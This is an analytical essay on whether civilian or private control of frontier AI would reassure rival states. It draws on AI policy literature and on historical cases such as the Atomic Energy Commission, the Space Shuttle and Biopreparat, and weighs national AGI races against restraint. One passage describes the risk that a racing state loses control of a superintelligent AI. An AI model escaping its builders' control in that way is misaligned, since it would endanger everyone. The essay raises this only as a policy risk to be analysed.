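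The rival might have something to observe again if the armed forces later installed the model in a weapon. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable because weapons are specialized and militaries have to test and deploy them. Specialized hardware can even reassure a rival. In Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to deploy the Aegis missile-defense system in the Black Sea. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do little against Russia's, which fitted the American explanation that the deployment was aimed at Iran. That explanation would be less convincing if a more general AI model could help Aegis track longer-range missiles, although the interceptors would still limit what it could hit.

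Visible hardware does little to help a rival tell whether frontier AI is civilian or military. A state could use a model for cyber operations, intelligence analysis, military planning or weapons research without putting it in anything that looks like a weapon. Having the best general model might also matter most for these uses.

Hickey's last factor, deployment, includes the rate at which progress in civilian AI converts into progress in military AI. If a 10% improvement in civilian models improved military capabilities by 9%, the rate would be 0.9, and a rival would have good reason to count all civilian progress as military progress. In mid-2024 Hickey thought the rate was low, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces had made little use of them. It has probably risen since then, given that Anthropic has put its Claude models into classified government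 systems.

AI may also help the rival detect a hidden military program. Intelligence services collect more satellite and sensor data than their analysts can review, and models can sort through it and combine different kinds of evidence. A state that wanted to hide a program would then have to fake several kinds of data consistently. Hickey leaves open whether this benefit will outweigh AI's usefulness for producing false information. But better analysis can only help when there is something to observe, and copying a model file to a secure network leaves very little evidence.

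So for most of the imaginary model's lifetime, a rival would learn more from a leaked contract than from the model itself. Hickey notes that a company's choice of partners, such as the US Defense Department, affects how others perceive its intentions. The semiconductor industry once depended far more on such partners. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker, at times received up to 95% of its revenue from the military or NASA. An outsider could reasonably have treated its chips as military products without examining them.

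### Judging the technology by who holds it

In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that a technology's features can't fully explain why states fear it. Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, for instance, but this troubles the United States much less than China's technological rise does. Rivals also consider which firm holds a technology and which country that firm belongs to.

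At each level, Kot asks how close the holder is to the military and how much influence the state has over it. The two can vary separately, since a state-owned company might sell only consumer goods and a private company might sell only weapons. The table lists the main signs a rival could look for.

| | Ties to the military | Ties to the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | Share of revenue from defense customers; joint projects with military-linked institutions; executives with military backgrounds; membership of defense research groups | State ownership; "golden shares" and other veto rights; political influence over board appointments; subsidies; former officials in management |
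| **Country** | A national strategy for joining civilian and military industry; military use of commercial technology; defense firms that have moved into civilian markets | State planning; state shareholders across the economy; laws that oblige firms to support state goals; agencies with the power to interfere in business deals |

Kot's country-level dimensions, civil-military integration and state-business relations, create different dangers. When civilian and military industries share technology, staff and facilities, the armed forces benefit from commercial progress even if nobody orders a company to help. Officials can order help from companies that are subordinate to the state, including those that have never done military work.

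Two developers could have equally capable models but different ties to the state. One might get 1% of its revenue from defense and have no state shareholders. The other might get 40% from defense, share a laboratory with the navy, have a retired general on its board and give the government a veto over major decisions. An army could use either model equally well, but a rival state would have more reason to expect the second developer's model to be used by the military. The rival would also have less warning if that happened, because the necessary contracts and working relationships would already exist.

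The strongest theoretical case that civilian control matters is that if outsiders can't tell a model's purpose by examining it, they have to rely more on what they know about the people and institutions in charge of it. A company that does little military work and can refuse government orders makes military use less likely, or at least slower. Civilian control would then reduce the danger itself and also signal what the government wants.

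Private ownership alone still counts for little, because a private company can do badly on both sides of Kot's table. The table also leaves out secrecy. A rival can't calculate the defense share of a company's revenue if some contracts are classified, and it may not know a joint project exists.

A company's good record may do little to reassure a rival that distrusts its whole country. Kot explains how such distrust develops. A government first restricts particular foreign firms that it links to a military. But a listed firm can reopen under another name, and checking who really uses each product is slow and expensive. If hidden military ties seem to be the norm, the government stops judging case by case and restricts the whole country, as Kot thinks Washington has increasingly done with China.

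Beijing could generalize about American companies in the same way. One frontier developer's refusal of military work would do little to reassure Chinese officials if they thought Washington could compel the company or turn to a competitor. To change their minds, the United States might have to show that its developers as a group could refuse, which is much harder to demonstrate.

Kot acknowledges that the evidence comes from a single case, American export controls on China, and may not apply to other pairs of rivals. It also omits China's view of the United States, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes American civilian control will reassure Beijing. Kot suggests, as a subject for further research, that Chinese officials may distinguish less sharply between business and government than Americans do, partly because Marxism treats the modern state as a committee that manages the affairs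 of the capitalist class.

Hostility could also explain the whole pattern. Perhaps Washington became more afraid of China for other reasons, and this fear led it both to tighten export controls and to see military ties everywhere. Researchers could test this by comparing two equally hostile periods, one with more separation between civilian and military work, but Kot concedes that no such pair may exist. Kot also describes distinguishability as an interpretation, not a material fact, which makes it hard to separate from hostility even in principle.

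Some historical evidence supports the pessimistic reading. The 1909 Declaration of London divided wartime cargo into goods used only for war, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and goods unlikely to be used for war. States dropped these distinctions once the world wars began because they came to believe that any extra resources would end up helping the enemy's army. A rival that already expects war may see commercial AI the same way.

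### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly impossible to tell apart. They think a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be different. It would need the very largest data centers, which satellites could spot under construction, and observers could identify the chips inside as AI chips. The economy couldn't depend on superintelligence before it existed, so until then inspectors could examine the project without learning much about anything else. Its builders could help by keeping the project separate from computers that run military AI. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the project would be easy to distinguish and have few uses, which is the best combination for arms control.

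Companies build enormous data centers for commercial reasons, and several of them openly want to build AGI. A company might train a better chatbot, sell it, use the income to train an even better one, and continue until it had something close to superintelligence, with a business reason for every step. There may be no point at which it switches from developing products to pursuing superintelligence, and so no switch for a rival to detect by satellite.

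Katzke and Futerman come close to conceding that a rival would struggle to tell civilian AI from military AI. They recommend that a treaty cover projects that develop frontier general-purpose systems, which is exactly what the leading commercial developers do. A frontier project may well stand out from ordinary AI work, such as a hospital's image-recognition software, but that doesn't mean a military frontier project would stand out from a commercial one.

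The argument about integration has a similar weakness. A finished superintelligence would be new to the economy, but the models leading up to it would already have millions of users. Companies run most of their models for customers in large data centers, so inspectors looking for a superintelligence project there might come across trade secrets or government work. The developer could avoid some of this by training models at separate sites from those that serve customers, although that might be expensive.

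The argument works much better for a treaty that limits the capacity of data centers. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what a data center was for, because an oversized one would break the rules whether a company or an army owned it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that enforcing even this limit could become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or found algorithms that needed much less computing power. But the limit would work just as well if the state owned every data center, so it doesn't show that a rival can tell civilian AI from military AI.

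They could also reply that gradual progress is less dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if capabilities jumped very quickly, since rivals could otherwise keep up. So if commercial AI gradually becomes superintelligent, the project may be hard to identify but also less threatening. This seems a fair answer for slow progress, but it doesn't help if the jump comes unexpectedly from a training run that looked, from outside, like all the commercial ones before it. A rival that took this possibility seriously would watch the largest data centers no matter who owned them. Private ownership would reassure it only to the extent that it believed the company could prevent the government from getting the resulting model.

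## Did civilian control of nuclear, space and biological programs reassure rivals?

The hope that civilian control will calm foreign governments is much older than frontier AI. In late 1945, Congress considered the May-Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large role in overseeing atomic research. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they feared, among other things, that other countries would take military control as a sign that the United States saw atomic energy as a weapon. The scientists largely got their way in August 1946, when a new law put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. Enough Soviet documents have since become public to allow a rough check on whether Soviet leaders cared.

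### A civilian commission that made bombs

The Atomic Energy Commission was clearly civilian in some respects. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's main production plants, all its fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and even its finished bombs.

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), however, put the commission's peaceful aims second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". A serving or retired officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application. The commission also had to keep a committee of Army and Navy representatives fully informed about military matters, and the committee could take objections to the two services' secretaries, who could take them to the president. The commission could make bombs with the president's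 consent, given at least once a year, and the president could order it to hand them to the armed forces.

The work went on much as before. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported that the wartime Manhattan District had more than 5,000 direct employees and its contractors had over 50,000 more. The commission took over the district's staff, property and contracts.

Civilian control did restrain the military for a while. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, explains that the armed forces at first couldn't even look at bomb casings without a full FBI background check. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had fissile material for 13 bombs. By 1953 the United States had about 1,000 bombs, and the commission held all but a few dozen. By 1961 the country had about 18,000, and the military controlled 90% of them.

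This reversal took several decisions, so a foreign observer would not have found a clear moment when civilian control ended. In 1950 Truman gave the military 90 bomb assemblies, without their nuclear parts, for training. In 1951 he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without consulting the commission first. By 1959 Eisenhower had given the Defense Department full control of every weapon stationed away from the main stockpile.

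Wellerstein still thinks civilian custody mattered, because the early commissioners were more cautious about using the bomb than the generals. If so, civilian control may have made the Soviet Union safer, whether or not its leaders believed it did.

Soviet officials could easily learn how the Atomic Energy Commission was organized. TASS, the Soviet news agency, was already compiling digests of the congressional debate in October 1945. The law was public, and the commission published regular accounts of its work. Its *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* described the move from military to civilian management and included an organization chart and lists of senior staff and national laboratories.

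The United States kept the number of its bombs secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law, complained that only the commissioners, senior military men and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. So Soviet officials could see who ran the program but not the size of the arsenal that threatened them.

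### What Soviet leaders made of it

Eight weeks after Truman signed the law, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent Moscow a long assessment of American policy, *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US* (Novikov, 1946). It argued that the United States wanted to dominate the world and was using its diplomacy, armed forces, industry and science to do so. It cited, among other evidence, a military budget more than ten times that of 1938 and plans for 228 bases and radio stations in the Atlantic and 258 in the Pacific, but it did not mention the civilian commission.

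Novikov did pay attention to American domestic politics. His telegram describes the resignation of Henry Wallace, a cabinet member who favored cooperation with Moscow, as a victory for the most reactionary Democrats. He evidently thought that some domestic choices revealed American intentions, but he gave no sign of thinking that civilian control did. The omission is suggestive but not conclusive, because this is only one telegram and Novikov was writing for Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, who was unlikely to welcome an optimistic report.

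A year later, the Soviet Union publicly attacked the role of private companies in American atomic research. In *For the Peace and Friendship of Nations*, Vyshinsky (1947), a deputy foreign minister, told the United Nations that DuPont, Monsanto, Westinghouse, General Electric and Standard Oil were "complete masters" of this research, and that their hunger for profit made American foreign policy more aggressive. He also put McMahon on a list of American warmongers. The speech was propaganda, so it is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders privately believed. But it fits Kot's suggestion that Marxism can lead officials to distinguish less sharply between business and government. A Soviet official who took Marxism seriously would have found corporate control of atomic research no more reassuring than military control, and possibly less so.

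The best evidence that the Soviets felt reassured is an April 1946 cable from the American ambassador, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). Smith wrote that Soviet leaders knew the American system of government wouldn't let Washington use its temporary lead in atomic weapons to pressure them. He cited no Soviet statement to support this, and he noted in the same cable that Soviet citizens and officials rarely dared to discuss atomic energy with foreigners. He also sent it more than three months before the civilian commission existed. At most, the cable suggests that American democracy, rather than a civilian agency, reassured Moscow a little.

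Stalin's conduct suggests that civilian control did not reassure the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, a year before the United States passed its civilian control law. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and Molotov condemned it as a way to keep the American monopoly. Forty years later, Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, was certain that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb.

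The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 probably came too late to affect Stalin's decision to build the bomb. It also didn't address the main Soviet demand, which was to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, because it gave a civilian commission legal authority to make more.

### What inspectors added to the label

International inspection later gave rivals better evidence about nuclear programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept these checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

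Under IAEA safeguards, a government first declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They try to notice in time if a "significant quantity" goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. None of these checks depends on whether civilians or the military run the plant.

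A hypothetical example shows how much inspection can reassure a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a declared plant is secretly supplying bomb makers. Labeling the plant civilian should hardly change that estimate. But if inspectors would catch such a diversion nine times out of ten, and they find nothing wrong, the rival should lower its estimate to about 4%.

Inspections can reassure rivals only about the places inspectors can reach. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons program, with some of the work done at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited for years. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which governments disclose more and inspectors can visit more places.

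The hardest case is Iran, where a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, runs the enrichment plants. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Low enrichment makes fuel for power stations, and further enrichment makes the same material usable in bombs. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz that Iran had not declared. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons until the fall of 2003. The IAEA reached a broadly similar view in 2015, and found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. So although a civilian body did run Natanz, it was very misleading to describe Iran's nuclear activities as a whole as civilian.

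A 2015 agreement dealt with this by limiting the material. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, under unusually close inspection. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, complaining that the limits would expire and didn't cover missiles. Inspectors could establish what Iran was doing with its uranium but not what it would do once the limits ended, which is close to the problem Patell and Guest describe for AI.

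Iran later exceeded the limits and in 2021 began enriching uranium to 60%, far above what its power reactor needs. By May 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had over 400 kilograms of this uranium, enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

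The attackers acted largely on what Iran would soon be able to do, and the inspectors' measurements contributed to the alarm. Inspection lets a government prove that its program is civilian when that is true, but it also lets rivals see when the nuclear material is no longer consistent with civilian use.

### A scientific satellite that suited the spies

The American space program began with a civilian project that had a hidden military advantage. The National Security Council's planning board prepared the draft policy *U.S. Scientific Satellite Program* (1955), known as NSC 5520, at the Defense Department's request. Its recipients included the CIA director, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the National Science Foundation and the National Academy of Sciences.

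NSC 5520 recommended launching a scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort in 1957 and 1958, and developing reconnaissance satellites. In *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955), the White House announced only the scientific satellite, presenting it as an American contribution to the research year. Even this openly scientific project, called Vanguard, was run by a military laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory. Vanguard's rocket grew out of research rockets, while the Army's rival proposal used a ballistic missile.

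Historians later saw a further motive in declassified council papers. A harmless scientific satellite would pass over other countries without their permission, setting a precedent for spy satellites to do the same. *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* (Hall, 1992) discusses this pursuit of "freedom of space" together with Open Skies, Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection. Historians still disagree about how much the precedent mattered to the decision.

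The Soviet Union treated the American announcement of a civilian satellite as the start of a race, and showed no sign of seeing it as a threat to resist. It approved its own satellite within two weeks and launched first. Sputnik, carried into orbit by a rocket designed as a missile, passed over the United States in October 1957. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had perhaps done the country a good turn by establishing freedom of space. Having sent a satellite over the United States, Moscow could hardly object to the principle of satellites flying overhead.

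In 1962, Soviet diplomats proposed a UN rule against reconnaissance satellites. They dropped the demand in 1963, when the Soviet Union had working ones of its own. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders accepted American satellites because they wanted to be free to use their own, though the evidence doesn't rule out other motives.

Congress separated civilian and military work more clearly in 1958, when it created NASA as a civilian agency and left weapons and other military space work to the Defense Department. Rivals could read this division in the law, watch NASA's launches and use much of its published science. There is little documentation of what Soviet leaders thought of NASA's civilian status at the time.

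The US government soon gave the Soviet Union good reason to withdraw some of whatever trust NASA's civilian status had earned. When the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA publicly claimed that the plane had been doing weather research, and American officials showed reporters a U-2 with NASA markings. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. The Soviet Union had caught the US government using a civilian agency less than two years old as cover for espionage. That summer, Air Force satellites called Discoverer, which the public knew as a research program, started returning film from the secret Corona spy cameras.

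### The Space Shuttle as a bomber

NASA, a civilian agency, managed the Shuttle, but the Air Force expected to use it and had influenced its design. In a 1976 study, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, two mathematicians at a leading Soviet institute, concluded that the Shuttle was chiefly a military system. The Space Review's *Target Moscow* reconstructs their reasoning from the study, which a Russian researcher recently found.

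They began with the economics. NASA said that a reusable vehicle would make launches cheaper, but they calculated that an ordinary rocket of the same launch weight could put about three times as much cargo into orbit. They reasoned that if the Shuttle made little sense for carrying cargo, it must have some other purpose.

They found one in the Air Force's requirements. The Shuttle had to be able to glide about 2,040 kilometers to the side of its path during its return. This would let it take off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, circle the earth once and land where it had started. It also had to be able to land with 14.5 tons on board, the same load it could carry from Vandenberg into one near-polar orbit. They calculated that any launch from Vandenberg would pass over Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first orbit. The mathematicians concluded that the Shuttle would probably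 serve as a bomber or a reconnaissance vehicle.

They then worked out how the Shuttle could attack Moscow. It would approach from the south, where Soviet radar was weaker, dive into the atmosphere and release a nuclear bomb at an altitude of 67 kilometers. The bomb would hit the city three to four minutes later, while the Shuttle fired its engines, climbed out of the atmosphere and glided home.

A large flaw in the plan, which the study doesn't mention, was that the Shuttle's cargo doors were on top and couldn't open during reentry. The mathematicians had also misread an official American report as calling the Defense Department the main future user of the Shuttle, when the report called it an important one. One of the flight plans they cited as passing over Moscow had been designed by NASA to avoid Soviet territory.

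But several of their facts were correct, and most came from published sources. The Air Force had demanded the long glide, and the Shuttle did turn out to be an expensive way to reach orbit. NASA had mostly deceived itself about the savings. The two men also knew about the Shuttle's civilian missions, including a European science laboratory to be flown in the cargo bay, and dismissed them as "good cover". Once they expected a cover story, evidence of real civilian use could no longer change their minds.

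The dates show that this study didn't lead the Soviet Union to build Buran, its own shuttle, although writers have often claimed that it did. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)*, the Soviet leadership approved Buran on February 17, 1976, nine days before the institute printed the first version of the study. The institute's director signed it only on March 24. Emil Popov, who had attended many of the meetings before the decision, also denied in 2005 that the study played any part.

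The approval decree is better evidence. In it, Soviet leaders wrote that Buran's first aim was to counter the likely adversary's growing military use of space. They told the Defense Ministry to set the technical requirements, and asked for cargo capacities close to the Shuttle's. The decree doesn't name the Shuttle or show that they feared it would dive on Moscow, but it leaves little doubt that they saw it as a military threat.

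Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the main Soviet space research institute, gave another explanation in 1995. He recalled that the Americans had announced 60 flights a year, which would take 1,770 tons up and bring 820 tons down. They had previously launched less than 150 tons a year and brought nothing back. His staff suspected that the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them home for adjustment. Mozzhorin was speaking two decades later, and it isn't clear whether the institute reached this view before the Buran decision. The Space Review acknowledges that nearly all the evidence about the episode comes from memoirs and the partial histories of organizations that worked on Buran.

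Soviet experts also disagreed about the bomber theory. Gleb Lozino-Lozinsky, whose bureau designed Buran's airframe, called it nonsense, but others were convinced. The Soviet Union had no civilian space agency, which may have made it harder for its officials to believe that NASA was civilian.

Some American officials foresaw that Moscow might misread the Shuttle. In 1978, William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, warned that northward launches from Florida could look like missile attacks on Soviet radar. He thought that, in the worst case, a Shuttle breaking up on such a path could provoke a severe Soviet response. Civilian operation of the Shuttle would have done little to help a radar crew decide within minutes whether a launch was an attack.

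Soviet complaints continued after the Shuttle began flying, though these were public statements with an obvious diplomatic purpose. NZPA's *Shuttle worries Russia* reported that within days of the first flight in April 1981, Leonid Brezhnev called for keeping weapons out of space, without mentioning the Shuttle directly. The Christian Science Monitor's *It's a bird, it's a plane, it's the secret Soviet space shuttle* noted that by late 1984 TASS was warning of the program's increasingly military direction. The warning had some basis, because the next month's flight was due to carry a military intelligence satellite.

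### Biopreparat and the false label

The Soviet Union used a civilian label to conceal one of the largest weapons programs of the Cold War. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but allows protective and peaceful research, and has no inspection system. At about the same time, it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make these, but it also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Military officers held senior posts there, and the Defense Ministry was its customer.

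Western governments had suspected Soviet cheating, particularly after an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they knew little about Biopreparat's real purpose until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said it had more than 30,000 staff.

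The organization stayed hidden largely because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same microbes, fermenters and safety equipment. When American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive. Pasechnik's account had told the visitors where to look, and they saw equipment that made little sense for defensive work, such as a steel chamber that appeared to be for explosive tests.

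After the weapons work was exposed, the civilian label offered almost no reassurance. Britain and the United States wanted access to the laboratories, and in September 1992 Russia agreed to mutual visits to nonmilitary biological sites. Russian experts visited American facilities, including some that belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The visits ended within a few years, after disputes over access and over what they had shown. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories, so the visitors still couldn't rule out that weapons work had moved there. Drug companies also feared that foreign inspectors would learn their trade secrets, an example of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe call integration.

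Alibek later wrote that Soviet specialists were suspicious of the United States too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and much of Fort Detrick, the center of the American program, had become a civilian cancer research institute, but the specialists assumed the renunciation was a trick. Alibek visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons program, but was then under pressure at home to report the opposite. This is one defector's account, and it is favorable to the country that took Alibek in. If it is right, the Soviet specialists dismissed a real conversion, much as the mathematicians had dismissed NASA's science missions. The specialists were themselves running a weapons program behind a civilian label, so they had good reason to think that others would do the same.

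### When a civilian form carried information

| Program | What the rival could check | How the rival responded | When the civilian form would have been informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Its legal form, but not the stockpile | Kept building its own bomb; no known sign that the form mattered | If the commission could have refused to make weapons |
| Iran's enrichment program | Declared uranium, while inspectors had access | A deal in 2015, American withdrawal in 2018, attack in 2025 | While measurements matched civilian needs and hidden sites seemed unlikely |
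| Scientific satellite and NASA | Launches and published science | Raced to launch first; accepted spy satellites once it had its own | If the government had never used civilian science as cover |
| Space Shuttle | Design and published Air Force requirements | Approved Buran with military aims | If the design had made sense without a military customer |
| Biopreparat | Very little before the 1989 defection | Demanded visits to laboratories | Only with access to the laboratories, including military ones |

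These cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Governments investigate and historians write about the programs that caused alarm, while a civilian program that reassured its neighbors would leave few documents. Most of the cases also come from one bitter rivalry. But none of them provides good evidence that civilian control alone changed a rival's mind, and rivals focused much more on weapons, material, equipment and military customers.

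The state ran all of these programs, whereas companies build most frontier AI. An American president could give orders to the Atomic Energy Commission or NASA, so their civilian heads did little to limit what the government could do. A rival could learn more from civilian control of AI than from civilian control of the bomb, provided companies can refuse such orders.

Companies wouldn't automatically be more reassuring, however. Contractors supplied most of the workforce in the American atomic program, and Vyshinsky criticized the United States for involving them. Soviet analysts looked for a military purpose behind the Shuttle partly because they couldn't make sense of its economics. AI companies are building enormous data centers before they know whether they will earn the money back, and a foreign analyst who doesn't believe the business case may well look for a military purpose there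 too.

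## Would a government-run AGI program alarm rivals more than private development does?

The best-known American advocates of a national AGI program openly want military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring an advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expected the US government to take over AGI development, partly because start-ups seemed unable to protect it from Chinese spies.

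Aschenbrenner also argued for a large lead on safety grounds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that the United States could use part of such a lead to make its AI controllable, and then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. In a close race, it might not dare to slow down. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris argued that American laboratories and data centers were badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage.

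The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea some official standing in November 2024. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which would give it top priority for resources.

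The commission doesn't seem to have meant state ownership. Michael Kuiken, one of its members, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Such a program would look more like defense contracting or soft nationalization than like the Manhattan Project, but it would share that project's urgency and its aim of beating rivals.

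### How a program could provoke an attack

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) contrast their approach with calls to seize a monopoly on superintelligence. They expect the major powers to deter each other from trying, since states already have the motive and the means, such as cyberattacks, to threaten any AI project they consider destabilizing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing the situation, not recommending attacks, and they think careful management could make it stable.

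Katzke and Futerman explain in more detail why a rival might attack. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that motivate a race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and want above all to survive. China and Russia rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect them from the United States. If they believed that an American project would remove their ability to retaliate, they would see it as a threat to their existence.

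Rivals would also have to act early, because the finished system would leave them unable to resist. An all-out attack would invite nuclear retaliation, which would be about as bad as letting the project succeed. But a government might hope to contain a smaller attack, such as hacking the project's computers or firing conventional missiles at data centers and chip factories. Each side would know that the other wanted to avoid nuclear war, which might make the risk of escalation look bearable.

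Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of such a conflict, and they think all of them fail. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project's electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of leading researchers would probably give it away. Or the rival might think it could win. In that case the two sides would be so close that neither would have time for safety, and Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead wouldn't exist.

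War is one of three dangers they think a race would bring. Another is that the winner loses control of its own AI. The rapid improvement that would make superintelligence decisive would also leave little time to develop new ways to control it. Other countries have reason to fear this too, because an AI that could defeat any army would endanger everyone if its builders lost control of it.

The remaining danger is to the winner's political system. Whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over the courts, the legislature and the rest of the armed forces, so a coup would be much easier. Foreign governments would have another reason to expect American intentions to change. Katzke and Futerman note that the people in control could work for a company or for part of the national security establishment, so private ownership doesn't remove this danger.

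### Why restraint might be possible

People who want to race to AGI often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with hypothetical payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each side should therefore race if it expects the other to hold back, because 4 is more than 3, and also if it expects the other to race, because 2 is more than 0.

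Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race make it a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth so little because the winner would still face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own democracy.

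Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. With these payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%, so on these payoffs a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

That result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If a lone winner got 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who thinks the United States could control superintelligence and stay democratic will probably value winning fairly highly, so Aschenbrenner's supporters are unlikely to find the trust dilemma persuasive unless they first accept the dangers.

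Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how restraint could fail. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States held back, there would be a 20% chance that China would build it, which Washington considers an equally bad outcome. The United States would then go ahead unless China brought that 20% below 10%. Leaving superintelligence to Chinese companies wouldn't do this by itself, because they could build it too.

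### Ownership, secrecy or the aim of dominance?

None of this reasoning depends on state ownership. In the trust dilemma, a country defects by developing superintelligence, whether the government or a private company does the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing just as broadly, as acting mainly to get AGI before others. They infer that a racing country would avoid anything that might slow its own developers and would try to slow everyone else's. A government could do both by leaving its companies unregulated and restricting chip exports.

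Critics draw some of their evidence for an American race from private business. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) say the United States seemed to be moving in the commission's direction. They cite Stargate, a privately funded data center venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, compared with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped that powerful AI could bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse.

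The table applies their reasoning to four hypothetical projects. In each case, the rival already believes that superintelligence could be decisive.

| Project | Owner | Can rivals see the work? | Declared aim | Rival's reason to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared international laboratory | Several states | Yes | Benefits for all members | Weak, if the rival is a member |
| Companies racing to beat China | Private investors | Partly | Lasting American superiority | Strong |
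| Sealed company laboratory | Private investors | No | Profit | Depends on what the rival suspects |
| Classified national program | The state | No | Lasting American superiority | Strongest |

A project's declared aim seems to matter more than who owns it. But even a project with peaceful aims could alarm a rival, because a state that behaves well now may not do so once nobody can resist it (the power shift problem). The alarm therefore depends most basically on the rival's belief that the project could deliver a decisive lead. Declaring dominance as the goal increases the alarm by removing doubt about American intentions.

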